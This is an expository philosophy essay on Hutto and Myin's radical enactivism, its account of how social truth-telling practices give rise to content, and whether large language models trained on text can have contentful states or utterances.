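# Radical enactivism and whether language models can have content

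## Radical enactivism, content and how language models are made

Radical enactivism, usually abbreviated REC (for radical enactive cognition), is a theory of mind that the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out in two books, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). They hold that the simplest minds represent nothing. In their view, an animal that perceives, acts and remembers is interacting skilfully with its surroundings, and it needs no inner description of them. They also hold that some thought can be true or false, and that such thought appears when creatures with simple minds join practices of making and correcting claims.

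The two claims are easy to reconcile in humans, because everyone who asserts anything was once an infant who grasped at things and followed faces. They point to different conclusions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models have learned from an enormous written record of people asserting, doubting and correcting one another, but they have had no infancy. They look like good candidates for true and false thought if it comes from linguistic practices, but bad ones if a simple mind has to be there first. Hutto and Myin appear to have written nothing on language models, so what REC implies for these models is other people's reconstruction.

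### Content

"Content" has a narrow technical meaning in this debate. Something has content when it specifies the world as being a certain way, and so can be correct or incorrect. The stock example is the sentence "Snow is white", which is true if snow is white and false if it isn't. Philosophers call the circumstances that would make such a sentence true its correctness conditions. States of mind can have them too. *Evolving Enactivism* defines being in a contentful state as taking "things to be a certain way such that they might not be so" (quoted in Evan Thompson's 2018 review of the book).

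Much of what people call meaningful falls outside this definition. "Hello" means something, but nobody can say it falsely. Smoke is a sign of fire. If a spectator sees smoke from a stage machine and calls the fire brigade, the spectator has made a mistake, but the smoke is not a false statement.

The printed words "Snow is white" also have content, and they are true, but the ink has no beliefs about snow. The words have their content because people read and use them, and philosophers call this derived content. Hardly anyone denies that a language model's output has at least that much, since a user who reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on a screen is reading a true sentence. The dispute is over whether the model itself has done something correct or incorrect, as a person does when asserting the same thing.

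### Enactivism and its branches

The term "enaction" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, enactivists look to living systems to understand minds, and they treat cognition as something an organism does with its whole body over time. They all oppose cognitivism, the mainstream view in cognitive science that minds work by building inner representations of the world and computing over them.

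Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have developed the original branch, which starts from the idea that a living thing makes and maintains itself. A bacterium has to keep repairing its boundary and feeding its metabolism or it dies, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. Sucrose is not food in itself, but becomes food because bacteria can metabolize it. Enactivists in this branch use "sense-making" for the way an organism sorts its surroundings by what matters to its survival. They connect sense-making with concern, value, perspective and meaning, though they don't mean content that can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thin account of sense-making plausibly applies to bacteria but explains little about richer minds, while a thick account would explain more but is hard to believe of a bacterium.

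A separate branch concerns perception. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argue that seeing depends on practical knowledge of how one's sensations would change if one moved. A person sees a tomato as a solid object, even though only its front is in view, because she has a practical grasp of how its look would change if she walked round it. REC began as a criticism of this theory. In *Knowing what?*, Hutto (2005) argued that O'Regan and Noë presented their account as one about skill but then returned to the conservative ways of thinking they meant to escape.

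Hutto and Myin then dropped the idea that knowledge mediates between perceiver and world, along with the idea of sense-making. They kept the thesis that basic cognition consists of patterns of interaction between organism and environment, which extend over time and involve the body as well as the brain. They also kept the thesis that the organism's past interactions and present surroundings explain its basic cognition. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is responding to sugar, and there is no need to add that it evaluates the sugar or finds it meaningful.

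Thompson thinks they remove too much. In his view, the enactive approach rests on both the interaction of agent and environment and the self-maintenance of living things. REC has only the interaction, and he calls the book "enactive mostly in name only".

The difference between radical and original enactivism matters for language models because most of the enactive writing about them comes from people close to the original branch. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examine whether language models are agents. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, dispute common claims about the models' linguistic abilities. Xabier Barandiaran and Marek McGann have both written on the original approach alongside its main proponents. An argument that a model lacks content because it has no metabolism and nothing to lose would rest on a premise about sense-making that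 Hutto and Myin decline to use, so it cannot simply be attributed to them. The computer scientist Peter Wallis comes closer to applying REC itself. Wallis (2021), in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding*, applied what he calls the radical enactivist agenda to getting computers to understand speech. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, argues that present language models do not understand language but "do" it.

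### Basic minds and Ur-intentionality

In REC, a basic mind is an organism's set of capacities for perceiving, acting, imagining and remembering without content. Hutto and Myin, in their introduction to *Evolving Enactivism*, apply the idea to bacteria, plants, non-human animals and people. People keep these capacities after they learn to talk. On this account, someone making her way through a crowded station is mostly exercising basic capacities, even though she could say many true or false things about the crowd.

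Hutto and Myin hold that basic minds are directed at things without representing them, and they call this Ur-intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a mind is directed at things, and most have assumed that a mind directed at a thing must represent it as being some way or other.

For example, when a fly crosses a frog's field of view, the frog's tongue shoots out. If some state in the frog's visual system represents the fly, it ought to represent it under some description, perhaps as a fly, as food, or as a small dark moving dot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that natural selection cannot settle which, because frogs that ate more flies would have left more offspring under any of these descriptions. Fodor took this as a problem for theories that derive mental content from evolution, while Hutto and Myin take it as a reason to stop looking for the description.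 On their account, the frog targets the fly because targeting flies kept its ancestors alive, but it does not take the fly to be anything in particular. When a frog snaps at a drifting seed, they would say that its visual system has failed to do what selection preserved it for, but not that the frog also believed something false.

Thompson objects that directedness always includes some way in which the object appears to the creature. A fly within reach, for example, stands out to a hungry frog but not to a cow. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study the structure of experience, also call this way of appearing "content", but they deny that it consists of inner representations. Part of the disagreement is verbal, as Hutto and Myin acknowledge when they warn that this looser usage would cause confusion. But Thompson also makes a substantive complaint, that they argue against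 representations in basic minds but never against non-representational ways of appearing. That does seem to be a gap, though it doesn't undermine their narrow definition of content, which is the one at stake when people ask whether a language model can say something true.

### The hard problem of content

Many philosophers would still say that the frog represents the fly, only crudely. Hutto and Myin answer with what they call the hard problem of content, which is to explain how anything in nature comes to have correctness conditions, using only materials that science already accepts. In a companion essay to the same book, they consider the usual candidates: covariation, structural similarity and biological function. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but a tree that grows two rings in a strange year has not misrepresented anything. A crack in a wall may follow the same line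 as a river, but it is not inaccurate where they diverge unless somebody uses it as a map. Biological function gets further because it brings in a kind of norm, by which a heart that stops pumping has failed at what hearts are for. But failing at a function is different from saying something false, and the frog example shows how much a function leaves undetermined about what is represented. All three candidates lack a standard of truth, which Hutto and Myin look for in the shared practices in which people make claims and hold one another to them.

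According to this argument, if defenders of natural representations use "information" to mean only covariation, the notion is scientifically respectable but yields no content. If they mean something richer, it may yield content, but they then have to explain the richer notion.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the argument is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen works by writers, including Marcin Miłkowski, Cameron Buckner and Gualtiero Piccinini, who think the problem is already solved, solvable in principle or avoidable. Other critics accept the argument but use it against Hutto and Myin. They argue that if nature contains no content, social practices cannot supply it either, because they are part of nature. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for someone who restricts the explanation to covariation, structure and function, and that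 they themselves also draw on anthropology and developmental psychology. This reply shows that their account is not ruled out from the start, but it doesn't yet show that the account works.

This dispute matters a good deal for language models. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity inside a model that rises and falls with the distance between the cities being discussed. If Hutto and Myin are right, the researcher has found covariation, perhaps with some structural similarity, and needs something more before calling it a representation of distance. The finding may be most of what is needed if their critics are right, and social practices would then hardly matter.

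### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

At the start the parameters are random and the predictions useless. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and at each position compare its prediction with the token that actually comes next. They measure the error as

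$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the text reads "Snow is white". If the model gave "white" a probability of 0.05 after "Snow is", that position adds about 3.0 to the error (using natural logarithms). If it gave "white" 0.6, the position adds about 0.5. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats across the whole body of text. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and computes again.

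This procedure measures success against the text, so where a document reads "Snow is black", the model does better by predicting "black". Truth still affects the model indirectly, since people write "Snow is white" more often than "Snow is black" partly because snow is white, and since the text includes many corrections of mistakes. This is why the record of language use can look like enough for content. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) accept much of this in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. They argue that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, and that a model can capture the statistical outline of those patterns. But they also hold that such statistics reflect only part of meaning, because written words are only one part of using language.

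A model fresh from pretraining continues text. It doesn't reliably answer questions, because a question in a document is often followed by another question. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, fit a scoring function to those judgements, and adjust the model so that its responses score higher. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the human judges with an automatic check that rewards the model when its answer matches the correct one or its code runs. Unlike next-token prediction, these scores and rewards depend on an assessment of what the model produced, and sometimes of whether it is right, which bears on REC.

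All of this describes a system that takes in text and puts out text, but the newest systems do more. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students, use "LLM" where the context calls for it to cover large models that process images, computer code and tool commands as well as natural language. They define an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", a program that assembles the model's input, keeps track of the state of the task and calls outside tools such as a web browser. The harness runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next action, so no person needs to guide each step. Some harnesses also use the feedback to change how the agent behaves in future. Van Duijn and colleagues also report that learning while the model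 is in use has a growing role in a field that had long concentrated on learning during training.

"Text-trained" accurately describes the pretraining of a purely linguistic model, but it is incomplete for a system that has also learned from images or from the results of its own actions. An argument against content that assumes the model has learned only from words applies to the purely linguistic model and needs restating for the other kind.

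## How Hutto and Myin think social practices produce content

Hutto and Myin hold that content appears when creatures with basic minds take up practices of making and correcting claims. But it is not obvious how such creatures could take up these practices. A child who learns to answer "What's that?" has to notice the thing, follow the adult's pointing finger and remember a word. If she needs contentful thoughts to do any of this, she had content before she joined the practice that is supposed to produce it.

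### The circularity worry

Hutto and Myin set out the worry as three claims:

1. Taking part in social practices, and mastering them, requires cognition.
2. Cognition entails intentionality, that is, being directed at things.
3. Intentionality entails content.

Hutto and Myin accept that joining a practice takes cognition and that cognition is directed at things, but they deny that directedness entails content. If it did, only creatures that already had content could join a practice, so content could not come from practices. They call directedness without content Ur-intentionality. On their account, an infant can look at a cup, reach for it and follow her father's gaze towards it without taking the cup to be any particular way. If such abilities are enough for her to join a practice, the account is not circular.

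That condition is hard to meet, because everything a learner needs before joining these practices has to work without content. The philosopher Glenda Satne, who developed this part of the programme with Hutto, shows how easily an explanation can assume the content it is meant to explain. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* (Satne 2016) examines the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who also thinks that human thought grew out of cooperation. Tomasello posits an intermediate stage at which two individuals pursue a goal together, before whole groups share conventions and institutions. He requires each partner to have the goal of doing the thing with the other, and both to know that they share it. When the partners are at odds, this requires me to know that you know that I know. Satne objects that thoughts about another person's thoughts already seem to have the kind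 of content that the stage should help to explain.

Satne's own sketch requires less, namely a tendency to conform to what others do, some ability to coordinate with them, and sensitivity to their approval and disapproval. A child might reach for the stove, see her mother's face change and draw back. She has then responded to a norm, but she need not have represented the rule or her mother's opinion of her. Satne points out that if people perceive some of one another's states of mind directly, without inference or simulation, we can make sense of social exchanges in babies only two months old. If she is right, a creature with only a basic mind can go much of the way toward joining a practice.

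### What they take from neo-pragmatism

Satne takes the idea of conformism from the philosopher John Haugeland, who in 1990 sorted theories of intentionality into three groups. Neo-Cartesians, such as Fodor and Ruth Millikan, think that individual minds have content before there are any social practices. Neo-behaviourists, such as Daniel Dennett, treat content as something observers ascribe to make sense of behaviour. Neo-pragmatists explain content by social practices. In the passage Satne quotes, Haugeland compares things that have content to ritual objects and tools, which are what they are because of the role a community gives them.

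Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, revived the baseball analogy and argued that none of the three positions succeeds alone. According to *The primacy of skilled intentionality*, a reply to their paper, they object that neo-Cartesians have not explained how natural selection and learning could produce anything true or false. They find the other two positions circular because both presuppose people who already have states of mind directed at things. An observer who ascribes beliefs to a neighbour, for example, must already be able to think about the neighbour.

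Hutto and Satne want philosophers to ask how content arose, instead of which natural property it reduces to, and to stop assuming that all intentionality has content. The three groups can then divide the labour. A biological account in the neo-Cartesian style can explain how organisms come to be directed at things, provided it isn't also meant to explain truth. The neo-pragmatists can explain truth and falsity through communal practice, without having to explain every kind of directedness that way.

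In a comment on one of Hutto and Myin's online essays, the philosopher Carl Sachs observed that they sometimes write as if Fodor were right about what content is and wrong only about simple minds. At other times they rely on social practices, which would suit a theory like Robert Brandom's. On that theory, a claim gets its content from what it commits the speaker to and what would entitle her to it. Sachs thought this kind of theory was the better fit. Myin and Jasper van den Herik later gave an account that moves in that direction, though they still define content by truth and accuracy.

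Some neo-pragmatists reject Hutto and Satne's help. Martínez Moreno and Heras-Escribano argue that Hutto and Satne misread the school. In their view, Brandom and John McDowell always had room for directedness without content, so Ur-intentionality only restates a familiar idea. They also argue that these philosophers were describing what content consists in, not how it first came about. This matters for the charge of circularity, because a history can't be circular when nothing can exist before itself. An account of what something consists in can include mutual dependence, as when we say that buying depends on selling and selling on buying. If content and practice depend on each other in that way, there is no contradiction to remove. How creatures first came to have both is still a fair question, and it is the one Hutto and Satne wanted to answer.

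Hutto and Myin's approach also depends on what Hutto and Satne call relaxed naturalism. Strict naturalists try to reduce content to a short list of properties such as covariation and biological function, while relaxed naturalists also draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience. Relaxed naturalists expect philosophy and science to constrain each other without reducing one to the other. The philosopher's job is then mostly to clarify the question and assemble findings into "sketches of plausible explanations".

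Hutto and Myin rely on relaxed naturalism to answer critics such as Nikolai Alksnis and Lawrence Shapiro, who argue that REC faces the hard problem of content too. Relaxed naturalism lets Hutto and Myin say that a social account has more resources than the theories they reject. But anthropologists who describe people correcting one another's claims already use the notion of a correct claim. Alksnis and Shapiro could accept all of the anthropology and still ask whether it explains how a standard of truth arises or only records that people have one.

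### Being specific and specifying

*A twofold tale of one mind* (Myin and van den Herik, 2020) gives the fullest account of what social practices add. It starts by distinguishing being specific to something from specifying it. Suppose it is raining in the town of Hatfield. The soil absorbs the drops, so its wetness is specific to the rain, but it does not describe the weather. Someone who judges "It is raining in all of Hatfield today" is describing the weather, and can get it wrong. If the rain has missed the northern half of the town, her judgement is false, but the dry soil there does not misrepresent anything.

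Vervet monkeys are a harder case. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles, snakes and baboons, and other vervets respond to them. Myin and van den Herik accept that each call is specific to a kind of predator and that vervets communicate with the calls, but they deny that a call specifies anything. A call succeeds when the monkeys escape the predator. Vervets don't then ask whether the call was true, and according to Myin and van den Herik they lack the skills to ask.

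Myin and van den Herik allow that a vervet that gives the snake call at a garden hose can be described as incorrectly signalling that there is a snake, but they think this description explains nothing about the monkey. They compare it to Wittgenstein's wheel that turns without moving anything else and so is no part of the machine. In their view, content starts to explain what a creature does only when the creature becomes sensitive to content. They also draw a comparison with marriage. Many animals live in pairs and raise young together, and an observer might see this as a forerunner of marriage, but calling the animals husband and wife would explain nothing more about them.

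Many scientists would object to this because they use "representation" much more broadly. In a comment on another of Hutto and Myin's essays, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson described how young songbirds learn. A fledgling listens to an adult's song, may then go months without singing, and then starts to sing, gradually sounding more like the adult. Birds that have been deafened never get the song right. Thomson took this to show that the bird stores a template of the song and compares its own singing with it. He considers the template a representation, which can be more or less accurate. Myin answered that hearing the song changes the bird's brain and that those changes later guide its singing, with no need for a stored description. He calls this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk.

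Thomson and Myin agree about nearly all the facts. They disagree about whether a structure that corresponds to the song, and that the bird uses to correct itself, is accurate or merely useful. Thomson's view fits ordinary scientific usage. Myin points out that a bird that fails to match the song has missed a target, which is different from saying something false about the adult bird.

### Content as a property of activities

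Myin and van den Herik say that content belongs to an activity in its context, rather than to inner states. They give the example of a designer who can draw chairs in detail. When she doodles absent-mindedly, her drawing involves no content, even though she learned to draw partly from teachers who told her true and false things. When a friend asks what the Eames lounge chair looks like and she sketches an answer, the drawing can be right or wrong, and it would be wrong if she drew a chair by Rietveld. The lines on the paper might be identical in the two cases. Because the friend's question makes the difference, Myin and van den Herik conclude that the content is not "in" the drawing.

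Myin and van den Herik treat arithmetic in the same way. When a person writes "5" in response to "3 + 2", her marks count as working out a sum because of how they fit into a wider practice of adding, checking and correcting. She can add by making marks because she gradually learned, among other people, to adapt her existing control of her hand to that practice. On their view, writing the figure is how she gives the answer, and there is no separate arithmetical mind that supplies the content while a motor skill moves the pen. Their comparison of a chess player with a toddler who copies the same moves also relies on the idea that two outwardly similar acts can differ because of their setting and their past.

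The act can be a statement, but Myin and van den Herik also mention questions and pointing at a red object to show that one understands what "red" means.

Critics have worried that REC splits the mind in two. Martin Weichold gives the example of a woman walking to a theatre. Her legs adjust to kerbs and passers-by, which looks like the work of a basic mind, but she is also walking to the theatre on purpose, which looks like the work of a mind with content. Defenders of REC would then need to explain how the two communicate. Sachs had earlier raised a similar difficulty about perceptual judgement, using the example of chessboxing, which he took from the philosopher Mark Lance. Chessboxers alternate between playing chess and boxing, but someone who sees that the kettle is boiling does not seem to alternate between two activities.

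Myin and van den Herik answer that the difficulty arises only if we picture an intention as an item inside the woman that directs her movements. On their view, she is walking to the theatre intentionally because of other things she has done, such as buying a ticket, marking the date in her calendar or asking a friend to come. They reject what they call the matryoshka model, in which a new ability contains the one it developed from as a separate part, like nested Russian dolls. This answers the charge of two minds well. It is less convincing about the moment of action, since a woman can decide to go to the theatre without telling anyone, marking the date or buying a ticket. Myin and van den Herik would presumably reply that she has learned to make plans and act on them, but that is true of her every evening, including when she walks past the theatre on her way somewhere else.

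Hutto and Myin apply the ban on inner content to the whole brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao asked what a single neuron could represent and concluded that it would be very little, perhaps only "I'm active!". A neuron responds to what reaches it without knowing anything about the world outside, even if evolution has coordinated its responses with that world. Hutto and Myin accept her conclusion and extend it to all neural activity. They hold that brains are sensitive to information, in the sense of covariation, but do not store it or pass it around. Myin and van den Herik add that people's contentful activities can still explain what they do. A plan or a teacher's instruction can explain an action, as long as we understand planning and instructing as things people do.

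On this view, whether a language model has content must be judged by what it does, in what setting, and perhaps by how it came to do it. A critic who finds only numbers inside a model has not shown that it lacks content, since a surgeon would not find content inside a person's head either, and a defender cannot establish content by finding an inner map of the world.

### Talking about talking

Myin and van den Herik argue that a practice becomes a truth-telling one when the people in it can talk about their own talking. They can ask "Is he correct in saying that?" or "How should I use this word?". Myin and van den Herik call this reflexivity, an idea van den Herik had already developed in his doctoral thesis. A standard of success is not enough, since squirrels can also succeed or fail at hoarding nuts, and vervets at avoiding predators.

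Myin and van den Herik adapt an idea from Fodor, who believed in the kind of mental content that REC rejects. Fodor wrote that people can have policies towards their own thoughts. For instance, a person can decide to believe only what she has checked. Fodor thought her thoughts already had content before she turned her attention to them. Myin and van den Herik reverse this order, so that people acquire such policies because other people first enforce them. Adults teach children not to lie, ask them whether they are sure, explain what words mean, and correct them when they say the cat is on the mat but it is sitting beside the mat. Children learn from this that a description can be wrong even when nothing they are trying to do depends on it.

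Standards of this sort go beyond what the speakers happen to be doing. Someone who asks whether a claim is true allows that they may have been mistaken, that another person may see it differently, and that further observation may settle it. Myin and van den Herik claim only that people understand, in practice, that how things are does not depend on what anyone says. They do not claim that people have special access to reality as it is in itself. A community can have such standards without a word for truth, as long as people use a word like "correct" to assess what someone has said.

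The account doesn't make clear who has to be reflexive, which matters for language models. Myin and van den Herik sometimes write about practices, which people can carry on only if they can talk about talk. Elsewhere they write about the individual creature, as when they say that the question of truth cannot arise for vervets because vervets lack the skills to take it up. The difference matters for small children. A toddler who calls a cat "dog" can be wrong by the standards of the adults around her long before she can ask what "dog" means. Her word may already have content if only the practice as a whole has to be reflexive, but it has little or none yet if she has to be reflexive herself. Whether language models have this ability themselves is partly an experimental question.

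### Four conditions

The following list of requirements for content is a reconstruction from Myin and van den Herik's argument. They do not give such a list themselves, and they are more firmly committed to some items than to others.

1. *An existing truth-telling practice.* They call this necessary for content to emerge. They also say that it is not sufficient for a particular act to have content, as the designer's doodling shows.
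2. *An act that people can judge semantically correct or incorrect in its setting.* They say that content needs this in addition to the background practice. The sketch of the Eames chair meets the condition because it answers a question.
3. *Reflexivity.* They say that taking part in truth-telling practices requires the ability to ask whether a claim is correct or how to use a word. This makes reflexivity necessary too, by way of the first condition.
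4. *A learning history that starts from basic abilities.* They don't use the word "necessary" here. In a note they write that a judgement's content "is constituted by" the history of the person and the species, and that one cannot consider it in isolation from that history.

Hutto and Myin never say that the four conditions are together sufficient. Their remark about what is needed in addition to the practice does suggest that a practice and an act open to assessment are enough for a competent adult, but such an adult already has the reflexivity and the learning history. The learning history is the hardest condition to interpret. It could be part of what content is, or it could be the way human beings happened to acquire it, and much of the disagreement about language models depends on which interpretation one chooses.

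In people the four conditions occur together, so there is seldom any reason to ask which of them content depends on. Myin and van den Herik do not include metabolism, consciousness or a special mechanism in the brain among the conditions. They also say that they have no argument in principle against truth-telling practices in other animals. As far as they know, no non-human animal has such a practice, but they treat this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

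### The kink

Hutto and Myin say that content-involving cognition differs in kind from basic cognition, but that there is no gap in nature between them. They call the transition a kink. A kinked line changes direction without breaking. Myin and van den Herik compare the transition to building in stone. People can build a cottage or a cathedral from the same material, by similar chains of small steps, but they can do things in the cathedral that nobody could do in the cottage. Myin and van den Herik think that human minds likewise contain no ingredient that animal minds lack, and that a new kind of activity arose as existing skills adapted to new circumstances, perhaps with some genetic change.

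In *From Deed to Word*, Danièle Moyal-Sharrock (2019) accepts most of this but rejects the kink. She argues that practices with content are a further extension of action and should not be called different in kind, and she asks why the result should have a kink if the process is seamless. She follows Wittgenstein's suggestion that a hurt child first cries and then learns exclamations and sentences as new ways of expressing pain, so that language grows out of natural expression. She also thinks that animals already have content, and cites crickets as well as the vervets. Some small male crickets produce the courtship call of a larger male, which makes them more attractive to females, and she counts this as false representation.

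Myin and van den Herik reply that she confuses being meaningful with having content. A cricket's call may mean a lot to a female cricket, and may mislead her, without anyone having claimed anything. They add that philosophers who credit animals with false representation need to explain what makes it representation, and that explaining human content by appeal to earlier content in animals would explain nothing. As empirical support for the difference in kind, they point out that only human beings accumulate and refine knowledge across generations and have libraries, calculating machines and the World Wide Web.

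Hutto and Myin are right that a gradual process can lead to something quite unlike its beginning. Their appeal to libraries is weaker. It shows that human practices have enormous effects, but someone who believes only in differences of degree could explain those effects by many small advantages in memory, imitation and cooperation. The main support for the kink is their definition of content. If only creatures who assess claims as true or false can have content, and only people do so, then there is a sharp line between people and other creatures. Moyal-Sharrock would draw the boundaries of content differently, and evidence about how crickets behave is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

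Other opponents of the kink think that even language involves no content. Myin and van den Herik call this position *really* radical enactivism, and van den Herik had once defended it. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion* (2015), which draws on each of Haugeland's three groups. He agrees with neo-Cartesians that if there were content it would have to start in the mind, and with neo-behaviourists that ascribing it is a device for predicting what higher vertebrates will do. He takes the primacy of language from neo-pragmatists, but concludes that an illusion of content in language produces the illusion of content in thought. The commentary *Behaviourism Redux* similarly reads Hutto and Satne's own project as an explanation of why people ascribe content to one another when there isn't really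 any. Hutto and Myin, however, say plainly that they are not eliminativists. If Rosenberg is right, neither a language model nor the person reading its output has content, and the contrast between them has to be drawn in other terms, such as how each learned and what each can do. Most philosophers reject this conclusion, partly because Rosenberg appears to be telling his readers something true, which he could not do if his words had no content.

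### Whether the transition has an explanation

Heras-Escribano (2025) argues in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* that radical enactivists try to remove a contradiction without explaining how content arises. He agrees that intelligence cannot derive from social practices if one already needs content to join them. Radical enactivists try to avoid this problem by saying that biological functions give organisms ways of recognising one another and a tendency to conform, which let them join practices where content arises. In his view, they neither explain these mechanisms in detail nor set out the transitions clearly, and the passage from directedness to content is "simply assumed, not explained".

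Heras-Escribano's remedy combines ecological psychology with an account of social norms that does not treat them as descriptive. Ecological psychology explains perception through an animal's direct contact with its opportunities for action, such as a gap it can pass through or a branch it can grasp. He hopes this combination can explain the continuity between the two kinds of intentionality without appealing to representations.

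Heras-Escribano's criticism seems fair, though Hutto and Myin could reply that they offered their positive account only as a broad outline. When the journal *Philosophia* published fifteen replies to Hutto and Satne, the introduction to the special issue also left detailed answers to future work. Myin and van den Herik name some likely ingredients, including earlier forms of communication, a growing need to cooperate, and learning across generations, but these are still only circumstances in which content might have arisen.

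The hardest part to explain is probably the step from conformity to truth. A child who adjusts to approval and disapproval will come to behave as her community does, but a whole community can agree on something false. Satne raises this difficulty for Tomasello when she argues that speaking for one's group falls short of taking an objective point of view, and it applies to conformism too. Reflexivity looks like the best candidate for explaining the step, since people who can ask "Is that true?" can ask it of what everybody believes. But people can understand that question only if they already grasp the difference between what everybody says and what is so, which is what reflexivity was supposed to explain.

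Tomasz Korbak (2019) accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard in demanding an explanation of how content arises. They had criticised predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. They argued that a brain starting without content could not acquire any this way, a predicament they called "bootstrap hell". Korbak replies that learning without labelled examples can produce contentful representations, and that Hutto and Myin's own account of social practices assumes an equivalent feat of bootstrapping. He illustrates this with the neural language models of the time and with Brian Skyrms's work on signalling, in which senders and receivers start with meaningless signals and come to use each one for a particular state of the world.

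The signalling games would probably not persuade Hutto and Myin, who could class the signals with the vervets' calls as specific but not specifying. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. They accept that creatures without content can come to have it by interacting with one another, so they need a reason why a system could not do so by predicting. Their reason is that only a truth-telling practice contains standards of truth. That may be a good answer for a brain predicting light and sound, but it is less convincing for a language model, because the text it learns to predict is largely a product of those practices.

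## The case that text-trained models qualify

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from people telling one another things, asking questions and correcting mistakes. For someone who accepts REC, this suggests a short argument that some of what the models do involves content. Hutto and Myin have not made the argument themselves, but it starts from what they say about people:

1. Content depends on truth-telling practices.
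2. Content belongs to activities in their setting, so it does not require inner representations.
3. Truth-telling practices shape a language model's answers, and people judge the answers true or false within those practices.
4. Therefore some of a language model's activity involves content.

REC doesn't look for content in neurons either, so supporters who argue this way can set aside the common objection that models only predict the next token.

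### One exchange about Australia

Suppose a user asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it answers "Canberra". Its pretraining data will have included encyclopedias, school quizzes, news from the Australian parliament, and many passages correcting the common belief that the capital is Sydney. The people who wrote "Canberra" in these texts were mostly answering a question, reporting something or correcting someone. If Australia had moved its capital to Perth in 1990, they would have written something else, and the model would now answer "Perth".

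The setting matters too, as it did for the designer who doodled a chair and later drew one to answer a friend's question. If a user wants a name for her hamster and the model suggests "Canberra", the suggestion can't be false. If she asks for the capital of Australia, the same word is a correct answer and "Sydney" would be an incorrect one, so the tokens alone don't determine whether an output can be true or false.

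The user can also hold the answer to the standard she would apply to a pupil's. If the model had answered "Sydney", she could have looked it up and corrected the model. If she doubts "Canberra" and writes "Isn't it Sydney?", a current model will usually reply that Sydney is the largest city but parliament sits in Canberra. Since REC doesn't place the content of a pupil's answer inside the pupil's head, a supporter of REC needs some other reason to treat the model's answer differently.

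### How well the argument holds

People who reject REC will object to the claim that content depends on practices. Fodor thought individual minds had content before there were any practices, and Moyal-Sharrock attributes content to crickets. But the argument is addressed to people who accept the claim, and even for them the premises don't strictly entail the conclusion. If content depends on practices, there is none without them, and lacking inner representations doesn't rule content out if it doesn't require them. Neither point shows that an answer involves content whenever practices have shaped it and people judge it. The argument needs that as an extra assumption, which Myin and van den Herik never make in so general a form.

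Without some restriction, the assumption would also cover an atlas, which has only derived content even though truth-telling practices shape it and readers judge it true or false. A defender of the argument can reply that an atlas doesn't do anything, while a model responds to the particular question and changes its response when the user objects. REC gives this reply some support, since the toddler's copied chess move doesn't fit with anything else she does, but the model's "Canberra" fits with its other answers about Australia.

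However, supporters of REC use "content-involving" for the activities of organisms and persons, which they understand as interactions with an environment. They may have restricted the term this way only because they had no other cases in mind. If they mean the restriction strictly, a model's answer is not an activity in the required sense, and the argument fails however good the answer is.

The claim that truth-telling practices shape the answers also needs qualifying. The training text includes novels, jokes, advertisements and lies, and giving truthful answers is only one of the patterns a model learns from it. Children also hear stories and lies, but adults correct a child who answers "Sydney", and pretraining includes no such correction. Post-training may supply something more like it, though the argument as it stands doesn't rely on that.

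### Theories of language in place of theories of mind

Philosophers who don't start from REC have argued for a similar conclusion. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether models use words meaningfully or only produce their shapes, as an ant would if its trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence about Nero. He distinguishes theories of how mental states come to be about things from theories of how words and utterances come to mean something. He thinks most philosophers who discuss the models have applied theories of mental states when they should have used theories of linguistic meaning, because people interact with the models through language and theories of linguistic meaning explain what it takes to be an ordinary language user.

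Grindrod's main example of the mental approach is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. The paper argues that even models trained only on text may stand in relations to the world that ground their internal states and outputs, though it doesn't claim that the models understand anything. On Grindrod's reading, a state can be about a thing only if the two are causally linked and the system's history has given it a function that involves the world. Text can provide the causal link, just as it connects people today with Aristotle. The function is harder to establish, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could come from post-training in which people mark outputs as true, or from worked examples in a prompt. They also think a model might learn the standards of a narrow subject from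 text, as it might learn the rules of tic-tac-toe from records of games.

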